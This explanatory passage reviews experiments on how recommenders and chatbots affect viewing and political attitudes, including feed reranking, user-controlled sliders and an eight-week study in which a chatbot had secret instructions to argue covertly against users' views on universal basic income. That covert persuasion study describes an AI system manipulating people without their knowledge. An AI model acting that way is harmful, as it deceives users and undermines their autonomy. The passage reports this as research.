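Experiments with recommendations have found clearer effects on what people watch than on what they think. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations usually took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. The fourth experiment assigned people to videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

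The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the result doesn't rule out effects over months or on a few susceptible viewers. The change in viewing matters more for a retraining loop, because an operator who trained a new model on these sessions would be using data that the slant had altered.

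Attitudes can shift when a ranking changes the tone of what people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used language models to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days. Participants who saw less of the hostile and antidemocratic political content felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more of it felt colder by a similar amount. The study was about politics and did not vary recommendations by name, gender or race.

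### Letting readers correct the system

If a site infers a reader's interests wrongly, it could show the reader its estimate and let them correct it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment that tested this with 102 American voters, using a simple text classifier instead of an LLM. All participants rated 30 political articles. Half could also see the system's estimate of which topics and political positions they preferred, and could correct it with sliders.

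People with sliders made larger changes. Those who started with moderately or very partisan articles moved toward less partisan ones, by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2. Those who started with the least partisan articles moved slightly the other way. Each of these subgroups had only about 17 people with sliders, and the differences from the control group are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

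Political variety fell by almost the same amount with sliders (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) as without them (0.16). Participants with sliders became more aware of how narrow their recommendations were, but many evidently preferred them that way. A slider would let Sophie tell a site that she wants football, and her correction would also give the next model better data, but it wouldn't necessarily make her list more varied. The researchers recorded participants' gender but report no results by gender.

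### Eight weeks of covert argument

The longest of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

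Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Other participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, which moved them by 21 percentage points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

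The covert arguments had little effect partly because they were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in that group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% still never encountered it. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the others was about 0.057 standard deviations, still far less than the effect of one open conversation. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

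A news recommender ranks stories on every visit, whether or not the user brings up a subject. It can also affect the training data without changing anyone's mind. If Jack's list starts with politics, he may click on political stories more often without becoming more interested in politics, and the log will still link his name to the topic. So although the 1-point result suggests that covert persuasion in ordinary chats is weak, it doesn't show how much a name-based ranking would narrow what Jack reads. Velez and colleagues assigned arguments by participants' existing opinions, not by their names or demographic groups.
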